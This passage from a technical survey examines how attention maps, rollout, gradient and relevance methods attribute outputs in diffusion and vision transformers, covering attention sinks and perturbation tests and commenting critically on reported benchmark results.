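| Queries | Keys | What the block does |
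|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | Passes information between patches, like a U-Net's self-attention |
| Image | Text | Brings text information into the patches, like cross-attention |
| Text | Image | Brings picture information into the text tokens, which U-Nets never do |
| Text | Text | Passes information between words |

The text directly affects the image through the block of the attention matrix with image queries and text keys. A word's map comes from the column for its token in that block.

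The block with image queries and text keys also gives clearer maps than the one with text queries and image keys. With text queries, a word's weights sum to one across everything it attends to, so the 1,000 patches of an object can receive at most 0.001 each on average. With image queries, the weights sum to one for each patch separately, so all 1,000 patches can give the word a high weight. Shin and colleagues compared maps from both blocks of FLUX.1-dev against automatically generated object outlines and found that image queries gave more accurate maps in most layers.

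Papers name the blocks differently. Shin and colleagues call the block with image queries and text keys "T2I", because information flows from text to image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, call the same block "I2T", because the image attends to the text. Sequence order also varies between models. Stable Diffusion 3 puts the image patches first and FLUX puts the text first, so code that selects fixed rows and columns for one model will return the wrong block for the other.

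In the block with text queries and text keys, Shin and colleagues found that tokens mostly attend to themselves. *DCEdit* (2025) treats the remaining weights as a record of how the words' meanings have become entangled, and uses the inverse of this block to separate them. In a U-Net, the words' meanings mix only in the text encoder, whereas joint attention can continue to mix them while the image forms.

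Choosing layers is harder in a transformer than in a U-Net because there are more layers and their differences are less obvious. According to *FreeFlux* (2025), FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks of layers. The first 19 use separate projections for text and image, while in the other 38 text and image share the same projections. Shin and colleagues found that maps were noisier in larger models, and that the earliest and latest layers were the noisiest in every model. They ranked the layers on 100 prompts by how well the maps matched automatically generated outlines, kept the best five and smoothed the result.

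*Seg4Diff* (2025) offers a better reason to prefer certain layers than the plausibility of their maps, at least in Stable Diffusion 3. In some layers, the value vectors of the text tokens are much longer than those of the image patches, so a given attention weight transfers more text information. Perturbing the layers whose attention best matched words with regions reduced image quality disproportionately. The generator therefore seems to depend on the layers with the neatest maps, although this doesn't validate the map of any particular word.

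### Maps from attention outputs

Text representations change from layer to layer. *ConceptAttention* handles this differently, by adding extra tokens that go through the same changes but cannot affect the image.

The user picks some simple concepts, such as "dragon", "sky" and "background", each one token long. The T5 text encoder turns each into a vector. At every layer, the network's existing projections for prompt text convert the concept vectors $c$ into queries, keys and values. The concepts then attend to the image patches $x$ and to one another:

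$$o_c=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(q_c\,[k_x;k_c]^{\top}\right)[v_x;v_c]$$

The patches and the prompt tokens attend only to each other, as they would without the concepts. Information can therefore flow from the patches to the concept tokens but not back, so the concepts do not change the generated image. After the attention step, each concept vector passes through the rest of the layer, using the same weights as the prompt text, and then enters the next layer.

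The map uses the attention outputs, which are the mixtures of value vectors that each position receives, rather than the attention weights. For every patch, the method takes the dot product of the patch's output $o_x$ with each concept's output $o_c$, applies a softmax across the concepts, and averages the results over layers. A patch is bright for "dragon" if its output resembles the "dragon" token's output.

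Maps from attention outputs avoid one weakness of DAAM, which ignores the value vectors. On one test set, they had a mean IoU of 71.0 per cent, compared with 59.9 for maps from queries and keys and 29.7 for maps from the value vectors alone. The score fell from 71.0 to 62.0 when the concepts could attend only to the image and not to one another. The researchers suggest that attending to one another helps the concepts stay distinct.

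They tested the maps on photographs from two public collections with outlined objects. They encoded each photograph as a latent, added noise and passed it through FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 photographs with one main object each. From PascalVOC, they used 930 photographs with a single kind of object and 1,449 in the split that allows several kinds. The table gives the mean IoU in per cent.

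| Method | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one kind | PascalVOC, several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | CLIP | 32.9 | 31.4 | – |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP | 40.8 | 44.9 | – |
| Attention rollout | CLIP | 55.4 | 51.3 | – |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention | FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
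| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

Most of these comparisons change both the network and the method. Grad-CAM on CLIP may score lower than ConceptAttention on FLUX because CLIP locates objects less precisely, not because Grad-CAM is a worse method, and we can't tell which from the scores. DINO, a vision network trained without labels, came within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation without using any text. The fairest comparison is with raw attention from FLUX itself, which ConceptAttention beats by 11 to 24 points. But that baseline matches text queries with image keys, the pairing that Shin and colleagues found less accurate, so the advantage over a well-chosen raw map could be smaller.

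The researchers also made the test considerably easier for every method. They supplied the name of the object in each photograph, so the task was to find a known object. They added standard background concepts such as "grass" and "sky", and simplified names like "Maltese dog" to "dog".

More importantly, no prompt produced these photographs, so the scores do not show which word in a prompt caused a region of a generated picture. They show that FLUX's internal features separate objects well and that ConceptAttention can extract them. Even on a generated picture, a concept's map shows where the picture matches the concept, but not which word caused that match. OVAM's map for a word outside the prompt has the same limit.

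### Attention sinks

Attention sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to one even when nothing in the sequence is relevant to the query, and trained networks often put the excess weight on the same few tokens. In language models, the sink is usually the first token.

Sinks distort the maps of other words. Suppose "dog" always receives half of the weight that doesn't go to the sink. On a patch where the sink receives 0.2, "dog" gets 0.4, and on a patch where the sink receives 0.8, it gets 0.1. The map for "dog" is four times as bright on the first patch, although "dog" matches both patches equally well relative to the other non-sink tokens. Averaging over heads and steps does not remove this effect if the sink receives more weight in some regions than in others.

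Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 by finding the token with the highest average weight for each head and denoising step. In a middle layer, this token took 9.5 per cent of all attention on average, more than 400 times an equal share. It was a text token in 47,999 of 48,000 cases. They caution that the measure is biased towards text, because most of the queries come from image patches, and they did not identify the tokens. They also report that the sink was almost never at the first position, unlike in language models. But Stable Diffusion 3 places image patches before text, so the first position is a corner of the picture, and the sink could still be the prompt's start marker.

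In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image, with Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model that builds a picture in 13 stages from coarse to fine, each depending on the earlier ones. Infinity-2B's first token was the strongest sink in 37.5 per cent of heads and among the top five in all of them. In the diffusion models, no single token dominated in this way. In FLUX.1-dev, the strongest sink was the token at text position 7 in 13 per cent of heads, the last text position before the image in 6 per cent, and the bottom-left image patch in 3 per cent.

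Image patches made up 41 per cent of FLUX.1's sinks early in generation and 50 per cent late, but only 7 to 13 per cent of Z-Image's. The heads with strong sinks were nearly the same for short and long prompts, but the positions of the sinks varied much more with long prompts in both diffusion models. A user who wants to exclude sinks from a map therefore has to find them for each model and prompt instead of using a fixed list of positions.

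Newer generators create another kind of attention sink. Qwen-Image uses a language model as its text encoder and wraps the prompt in a chat template, which leaves five formatting tokens after it. For prompts averaging eight tokens, Li, Li and colleagues found that image patches gave these five tokens 19 per cent of their attention and the whole prompt under 5 per cent. With about 82 tokens, the prompt received more attention in total than the formatting tokens, but each formatting token still received seven times as much as the average prompt token.

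### Effects of suppressing sinks

Removing the most attended token, known as the sink, should change the picture a great deal if high attention means high influence. Wu and Summa tested this on 553 prompts from GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. They kept the seed fixed and lowered the sink's score until its weight was almost zero, letting the softmax redistribute that weight to the other tokens.

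Removing the top sink of each head barely changed how well the picture matched the prompt. CLIP-T, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, fell by 0.0005 when the sinks were removed in one layer and rose by 0.0009 when they were removed in three. Both changes are within the study's margin of 0.002 for practical equivalence. The score from HPS-v2, a model that predicts human preferences, did not change significantly either. Removing the top five tokens per head lowered the HPS-v2 score by 0.002, which was statistically significant but small.

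Removing sinks did change the images. On LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images, removing one sink per head in one layer gave 0.19, and removing five gave 0.31. In a stricter test on 64 prompts, Wu and Summa blocked the same token in every head. LPIPS was 0.35 when that token was the sink and 0.05 when it was chosen at random. Layout, colours and viewpoint changed, but the requested object remained. SDXL gave a similar result on 100 prompts, with smaller visual changes and no measurable loss of agreement with the prompt.

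Wu and Summa conclude that a token can attract a lot of attention without being necessary for matching the prompt. Their data support this for the measures they used. CLIP-T is a blunt instrument here, though, because removing a random token also left it unchanged. And for someone explaining one particular picture, LPIPS is closer to the question. If the target is the appearance of the image, the sinks had more influence than random tokens, and their high attention was informative. If the target is whether a dog appears at all, it was not. (They also tried replacing the value vectors and found no effect, but that experiment used 32 prompts and appears to have targeted the first position instead of the actual sinks.)

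Li, Yang and colleagues intervened in three ways on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks. A logit penalty subtracts 10 from the sink's score before the softmax, which cuts its weight relative to any other token's by a factor of about 22,000. Value substitution sets the sink's value vector to zero without changing the attention weights. Head pruning deletes the head's whole output. The table gives the average percentage change across two benchmarks of agreement with the prompt (GenEval and DPG-Bench) and two models of human preference (HPS-v2 and ImageReward).

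| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit penalty | −0.19 | −0.36 | −2.79 |
| Value substitution | −0.71 | −0.58 | −5.45 |
| Head pruning | −4.19 | −2.36 | −6.56 |

They interpret the second row as a sign that sinks' value vectors carry useful information. However, the logit penalty also removes that information, and it does less damage. This may be because the other tokens' weights grow to fill the gap after a penalty, whereas after value substitution the sink keeps its share of the weight and contributes nothing.

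Pruning did the most harm, but removing any 50 heads causes much of that harm. In Z-Image, deleting the 50 heads with the strongest sinks lowered the average by 2.36 per cent, compared with 1.84 for 50 random heads and 1.60 for the 50 with the weakest sinks. The differences are in the expected direction but small, and the random figure comes from only three draws.

The two kinds of generator differed most clearly when Li, Yang and colleagues removed the sink tokens altogether. Without its first token, Infinity-2B's GenEval score fell from 64.6 to 11.4, but it was 62.9 when they waited until the fourth stage to remove the token. Removing three sink positions from FLUX.1 for the entire generation lowered its score only from 67.1 to 64.8, and ImageReward rose slightly. However, Infinity-2B's first token is not a typical sink. It is the only token at the coarsest stage and represents the entire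 picture, so the score may have fallen because that content was lost, which would have little to do with the attention the token attracts.

Another experiment added a trainable token with no content of its own to FLUX.1, to test whether it would draw attention away from the sinks. The GenEval score rose to 68.9, but position 7 remained the top sink in 12.4 per cent of heads, so adding such a token does not yet produce clean maps.

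### Influence through other tokens

The experiments on Qwen-Image give a more serious reason to doubt a word's map. At the output of the text encoder, the formatting tokens contain almost nothing specific to the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, and for half of the 40 test prompts, the new picture's similarity to the original was 0.99 or higher. But inside the generator, the same tokens maintained the object's identity.

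The researchers traced how this happens by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens. In the first layer, the meaning of the prompt passes to the image patches. In the second layer, the object's identity passes from the patches to the formatting tokens. Deeper layers then use the formatting tokens, and most of the heads that still attend to the prompt's words have little effect. Removing a quarter of all heads in the late denoising steps, starting with those that attended most to the words, lowered the GenEval score by only 1.4 points.

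For the prompt "An apple", a map of "apple" averaged over all layers would thus come mostly from heads that hardly matter. The word determined the object in the first layer, and its influence then travelled through tokens that the user never typed and that a DAAM-style tool would leave out. The brightness of a word's map is therefore weak evidence of whether the word had an effect.

The results also differ between models. Sinks help preserve the object's identity in Qwen-Image, but Stable Diffusion 3 still generates the object without them. The two models have different text encoders and the researchers intervened differently, so neither finding settles how to treat sinks in a third model. It is safer to report the share of attention that sinks take, draw the map with and without them, and then change the prompt or the network to check any claim about influence.

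### Correcting maps for weak objects

Maps can also mislead when a picture contains several objects, because the more prominent ones attract too much attention. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ELBO-T2IAlign*, found that maps were worst for small, partly hidden or rare objects. In a demonstration with a toy sloth, the map weakened when they shrank the sloth, covered part of it, or surrounded it with other objects. Replacing it with an okapi, which is rare in the training data, had a similar effect. They attribute the problem to training data with few examples of some objects and few pictures containing many objects.

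The rarity of an object's name explains only part of the difference in IoU between objects. Zhou and colleagues counted how often each object's name occurred in a sample of 16 million entries from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. On COCO photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.5's mean IoU rose from 31.4 per cent for the rarest third of objects to 46.1 per cent for the middle third, then fell to 40.3 per cent for the most frequent third.

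Their correction estimates how strongly the model recognises each object. It adds noise to the picture, gives the network only one object's name as the prompt, and measures the error in the predicted noise. This error yields the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a value that the logarithm of the picture's probability under that prompt cannot fall below. The method repeats this for every object and converts the results $E_i$ into scores $S_i$, which adjust each object's map $A_i$ after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1:

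$$S_i=\gamma^{\,\mathrm{norm}(E_i)},\qquad A_i'=A_i^{\,1/S_i}$$

Here norm rescales the estimates to between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is normally 1/3. The exponent $1/S_i$ therefore lies between 1 and 3, so a map value of 0.5 ends up between 0.125 and 0.5. Self-attention then sharpens the edges, and a softmax compares the objects at each pixel.

The formula can only dim a map, so it can help a weak object only by dimming the strong ones more. But Zhou and colleagues also state that a higher $S_i$ marks a stronger object, and a higher $S_i$ means less dimming. These descriptions conflict, so anyone implementing the method should test whether it dims strong or weak objects more.

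The correction was evaluated on photographs from four collections, using prompts that listed the objects. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the image-text attention came from the joint matrix. The table gives mean IoU in per cent before and after correction.

| Model | PascalVOC | Pascal Context | COCO | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.6 → 68.2 | 40.6 → 43.6 | 39.2 → 42.2 | 22.7 → 26.2 |
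| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 51.2 → 51.7 | 36.2 → 37.3 | 35.3 → 37.3 | 22.5 → 25.0 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and smallest on PascalVOC, where few pictures contain many kinds of object. Some of the improvement comes from increasing the maps' contrast. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, giving every object the same exponent of 2 was alone enough to raise the score from 39.2 to 40.1. Rare objects gained the most of any group on ADE20K (4.7 points) but the least on COCO (2.2 points).

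Zhou and colleagues also report a score of 48.1 for DAAM on PascalVOC, while *ConceptAttention* reports 11.0 on the version with several kinds of object. Both tests use 1,449 pictures from the same collection. One difference is that Zhou and colleagues set a threshold for the background, whereas the ConceptAttention test assigned each patch to the concept with the highest score. Such choices can evidently affect the score more than the correction does.

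The method cannot recover an object that the model did not attend to. In one photograph, the model did not respond to a glass on a table, and the corrected map missed it too. A bigger problem for explanation is that the correction strengthens the map for a small object even when the generator really does attend to it only weakly. The user then loses a possible clue to why the object came out badly.

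## Attention rollout, gradients and relevance in classifiers

The main alternatives to raw attention maps come from work on classifiers, where the target is the score $y_c$ of one category $c$. Several apply to vision transformers, which, like diffusion transformers, treat image patches as tokens that exchange information through self-attention. A vision transformer also has a class token that represents the whole image, and it computes the category scores from that token alone. An attribution therefore has to trace how information from each patch reached the class token and how it affected the score.

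### Gradient methods

Plain gradient saliency scores pixel $x_i$ by the size of its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with that pixel:

$$S_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in a pixel, which is not the same as how much the pixel adds to the score. Suppose the score rises by the same amount as a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, then stays flat. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero and the pixel gets no attribution, although blacking it out would lower the score by 1.

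Gradients can also differ sharply between nearly identical pictures, which makes the maps speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to $n$ copies of the picture and averages their maps:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}S_i(x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

This removes much of the speckle but requires $n$ backward passes. The result still measures sensitivity and depends on the noise level $\sigma$ the user picks.

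Integrated gradients solves the problem of the flat score. It averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline picture $x'$, often a black one, to the real picture, and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y_c\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the brightness of 2 gives 1, which is what the pixel adds to the score. Over all pixels, the attributions sum to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. The method's weakness is the baseline, because a pixel that equals its baseline value always gets zero. With a black baseline, the darkest parts of a black dog receive no attribution, however much they affect the score.

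Grad-CAM works on features inside the network instead of pixels. Let $F^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at one location of a late layer with $Z$ locations. The map is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kF^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how strongly the class score depends on channel $k$. The maximum discards evidence against the class. Grad-CAM leaves out everything before the chosen layer, and its map is only as fine as that layer's grid.

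Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks and needs adapting for transformers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, applied it to the class token's row of weights in the last attention layer, treating each attention head as a channel. The final output does not work because the score depends only on the class token there, so the gradients for all the patches are zero. Grad-CAM's maps change with the class, but Chefer, Gur and Wolf observed that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produce similar maps for every class in practice, even though the class appears in each method's formula.

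### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the chosen class's output a relevance of 1 and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron $i$ divides its relevance among the neurons $j$ that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_j^+w_{ji}^+}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}^+w_{j'i}^+}\,R_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $i$, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property known as conservation. This version of the rule leaves out evidence against the class.

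Transformers cause three problems for LRP. Their activation functions produce negative values, but the LRP rule assumes there are none. Their residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can combine large numbers that nearly cancel. If the two branches contribute 1,000 and −999, splitting a relevance of 1 proportionally gives them 1,000 and −999, which sum correctly but are useless as scores. Finally, attention multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the value vectors, and Chefer and colleagues proved that a proportional split then produces twice the relevance that came in.

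To fix this, they count only positive products and rescale the two branches by the absolute size of their totals. In the residual example, each branch then gets about 0.5. This keeps the numbers small and restores conservation, but it gives positive relevance to a branch that lowered the result.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed a problem with reading attention weights from the higher layers. By then each position holds a mixture of many input tokens, so attention to the fifth position is not attention to the fifth word. Attention rollout estimates the mixture from the attention weights alone and needs no backward pass. For each layer it averages the heads into one matrix $A_l$, whose row $i$ contains the weights with which position $i$ collects information. It then averages this matrix with the identity matrix $I$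 and multiplies the results, with the last layer on the left:

$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12A_l+\tfrac12I,\qquad \mathrm{Rollout}=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\hat A_1$$

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each position's existing representation forward. Weighting the attention and residual branches equally is an assumption, since their actual contributions vary.

Take a network with two tokens and two layers:

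$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.1&0.9\end{bmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity gives

$$\hat A_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{bmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.05&0.95\end{bmatrix}$$

and multiplying the second by the first gives

$$\hat A_2\hat A_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.725&0.275\\0.235&0.765\end{bmatrix}$$

According to the first row, position 1 gets 72.5 per cent of its information from token 1 and 27.5 per cent from token 2. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, each entry is a sum over paths. Information from token 2 can move to position 1 in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, or it can stay at position 2 in the first layer and move in the second, which contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

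Reversing the order of multiplication changes the first row to 0.68 and 0.32. Chefer and colleagues number the layers from the output backwards, so their formula begins with block 1, but the calculation is the same. They also use $I+A_l$ without the halves, which multiplies every entry by the same factor and leaves the map's appearance unchanged.

The same example shows what rollout leaves out:

- **Value vectors.** Suppose token 2's position supplies a value vector of zero in the second layer. The path worth 0.2 then carries nothing, but rollout still gives token 2 a score of 0.275.
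- **Feed-forward layers.** After attention, a small network processes each position separately. If it cancels everything that position 2 holds after the first layer, the same path is empty, and the score is again 0.275.
- **The class.** Suppose the classifier reads position 1, and token 2 raises the score for "dog" but lowers the score for "cat". Neither score enters the calculation, so the user gets 0.725 and 0.275 for both classes.

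Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from a position back to an input token. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, token 2 gets 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 and token 1 gets 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for attention flow. Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments because it needs so much computation.

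To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, ranked the words by the effect on the probability of the right answer, and compared this ranking with the rankings from attention. Over 2,000 sentences, the mean rank correlation in the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. However, raw attention from the first layer reached 0.69, so rollout and flow lose most of their advantage if the user picks that layer. They also compared the methods with input gradients on a larger model for judging the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order.

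They also warned against applying rollout unchanged to decoders, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. The first tokens receive more attention simply because more positions can attend to them.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, kept the idea of tracing attention through the layers but weighted each attention value by its effect on the class score. The calculation starts with $R=I$ and updates it at every layer, from the first to the last:

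$$\bar A_l=\mathbb E_h\Big[(\nabla A_l\odot A_l)^+\Big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A_lR$$

Here $\nabla A_l$ is the gradient of $y_c$ with respect to the attention weights, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathbb E_h$ averages over the heads. For a classifier, the map comes from the class token's row of $R$.

The gradient supplies much of what rollout lacks. Position $i$ receives the weighted sum of value vectors $o_i=\sum_jA_{ij}v_j$, so

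$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}}=\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

The value vector is one factor in the gradient, so if it is zero, the gradient is zero and there is no attribution. The other factor depends on the class and on all the later processing, including the feed-forward layers.

In the two-token example, suppose that the gradients in the first layer are zero. Suppose also that the weights in the first row of $A_2$, both 0.5, have gradients of 0.2 and 1.0 for "dog", and 1.0 and −0.4 for "cat". Token 2's score is then 0.5 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", whereas rollout gave it 0.275 for both. The product for "cat" is −0.2, but the method replaces it with zero, so a user can't tell whether token 2 was irrelevant to "cat" or counted against it. Like rollout, the method also adds up paths as if information mixed linearly from layer to layer.

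The 2020 version differs only in multiplying the gradients by LRP relevances instead of attention weights. The 2021 paper dropped LRP because the results were nearly the same without it. LRP needs a custom implementation of every layer, whereas the newer version only has to record the attention weights and their gradients.

The 2021 paper also covers cross-attention. It keeps separate relevance matrices for the receiving tokens $s$, the supplying tokens $q$ and the connection between them, $R^{sq}$, which starts at zero. A cross-attention layer updates the connection by

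$$R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+(\bar R^{ss})^{\top}\,\bar A\,\bar R^{qq}$$

The factor $\bar R^{qq}$ traces the supplying positions back to their original tokens, and $\bar R^{ss}$ accounts for earlier mixing among the receiving positions. The bars on both factors mean that each row of accumulated relevance, excluding the initial identity matrix, has been rescaled to sum to one. Later self-attention layers spread the connection further through the update $R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+\bar AR^{sq}$.

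### Deletion and insertion tests

Most comparisons of these methods use a form of the erasure test that Jacovi and Goldberg recommended for measuring faithfulness. A deletion test removes parts of the input, starting with the one that has the highest attribution, and records the class score after each removal. An insertion test starts with an empty picture and restores the parts in the same order. The area under each curve gives the result:

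$$\mathrm{Del}=\int_0^1p_c(x_{-r})\,dr,\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\int_0^1p_c(x_{+r})\,dr$$

Here $x_{-r}$ is the picture without the highest-ranked fraction $r$, $x_{+r}$ contains only that fraction, and $p_c$ is the probability of the class. A good attribution has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose a picture has four patches and an initial probability of 0.9. Removing the patches in one map's order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.26. Using another map's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.54, so the first map has the better deletion score.

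Chefer and colleagues call the deletion test a positive perturbation test. Their negative perturbation test removes the lowest-ranked parts first. It produces the same pictures as an insertion test, in reverse order, if both use the same filler for missing parts. The choice of measure also matters, and Chefer and colleagues measured how often the classifier's first choice was right, not its probability.

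The filler can also affect the result, because a picture with blacked-out regions is unlike the classifier's training pictures. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, used the median pixel value of their training pictures as the filler to reduce this problem.

### Rankings on vision transformers

Chefer and colleagues ran the perturbation tests on ViT-Base, a medium-sized vision transformer, using the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their 2021 paper added the version without LRP. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve, in per cent, when each method explains the predicted class.

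| Method | Highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| LRP back to the input | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| LRP, last attention layer only | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Gradient × relevance (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Gradient × attention (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

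The two gradient-weighted methods scored best, and rollout was close behind even though it ignores the class. When the methods explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, the score for gradient × attention improved from 17.32 to 16.72, while the scores for LRP hardly changed. Tracing attention through all the layers contributed only part of the gain. Gradient × relevance scored 18.01 and 52.43 with the last layer alone. Chefer and colleagues attribute most of the method's advantage to the weighting.

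They also compared the maps with object outlines, and gradient × relevance had the highest mean IoU, 62.0 per cent. *ConceptAttention* reports identical ImageNet-Segmentation scores for LRP, Grad-CAM and rollout. It lists them under CLIP, but they probably come from this ImageNet classifier.

In a separate test on film reviews, rollout put most of its attribution on the token that marks the end of a text. This looks like an attention sink, and multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers does not remove such sinks.

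More recent results are less favourable to this ranking. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, combined rollout with Grad-CAM. Their method, DAP, first computes a Grad-CAM score $d_j$ between 0 and 1 for each patch. It then multiplies the weights in every layer by these scores and rescales each row to sum to one:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{(A+I)_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_k(A+I)_{ik}\,d_k}$$

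(The paper's formula also contains $d_i$, but Jo and colleagues point out that the rescaling cancels it.) They tested the method on 800 ImageNet pictures, four from each of 200 categories, with vision transformers of four sizes. They compared it with methods including attribution rollout, which brings attribution signals into rollout, and AGCAM and LeGrad, which combine gradients with attention. Each cell gives the deletion score followed by the insertion score.

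| Method | Tiny | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.187 / 0.533 | 0.327 / 0.583 | 0.397 / 0.654 | 0.564 / 0.694 |
| Attribution rollout | 0.112 / 0.619 | 0.205 / 0.692 | 0.269 / 0.738 | 0.436 / 0.751 |
| Gradient × relevance | 0.162 / 0.542 | 0.243 / 0.643 | 0.309 / 0.703 | 0.609 / 0.632 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.211 / 0.494 | 0.205 / 0.689 | 0.248 / 0.748 | 0.383 / 0.795 |
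| AGCAM | 0.123 / 0.601 | 0.195 / 0.703 | 0.235 / 0.759 | 0.379 / 0.794 |
| LeGrad | 0.165 / 0.550 | 0.199 / 0.693 | 0.242 / 0.754 | 0.343 / 0.805 |
| DAP | 0.200 / 0.510 | 0.209 / 0.696 | 0.249 / 0.755 | 0.398 / 0.798 |

According to the abstract, DAP consistently outperforms existing methods, but the table does not support this. DAP did worse than plain rollout on the smallest model. On the largest, it beat the other rollout variants but lost to LeGrad on both tests. Gradient × relevance beat rollout on three models and lost to it on the largest. Grad-CAM did far worse than rollout in Chefer and colleagues' study, but in this table it beat rollout on every model except the smallest. The two studies used different pictures and scores, and may have adapted Grad-CAM to transformers differently, so neither ranking should be attributed to the methods alone.

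In an ablation of DAP, Jo and colleagues kept only the top tenth of the patches and measured how much of the class's original probability remained. On the Base model, 27 per cent remained with rollout, 57 with Grad-CAM and 63 with DAP. Applying the Grad-CAM scores once, to the finished rollout map, also gave 63 per cent. Combining the two methods therefore helped on this measure, but putting the scores into every layer added almost nothing.

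Jo and colleagues also compared each method's map for the predicted class with its map for the runner-up, using a class sensitivity score based on the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two maps. The printed formula, $1-\rho/2$, would give 0.5 for identical maps, but rollout, which produces the same map for every class, scored 0.000, so they probably calculated $(1-\rho)/2$. On the Base model, Grad-CAM scored 0.262, DAP 0.259, LeGrad 0.146 and gradient × relevance 0.027. If they did use $(1-\rho)/2$, the last score means a correlation of about 0.95, so a method intended to separate classes produced nearly the same map for both. Some similarity is reasonable, since the runner-up is often a similar animal with its evidence in the same place. GMAR, which uses gradients only to weight whole heads before rollout, also scored 0.000, so including gradients is not enough to make a map specific to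 a class.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, questioned removing negative values and compared three ways of weighting attention by its gradient: keeping only positive gradients (as Chefer and colleagues did in 2021), keeping the signs, and using absolute values. Absolute values produced the same map for every class. Signed values worked well on pictures with two kinds of object, marking one as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it, but gave poor maps for pictures with a single object.

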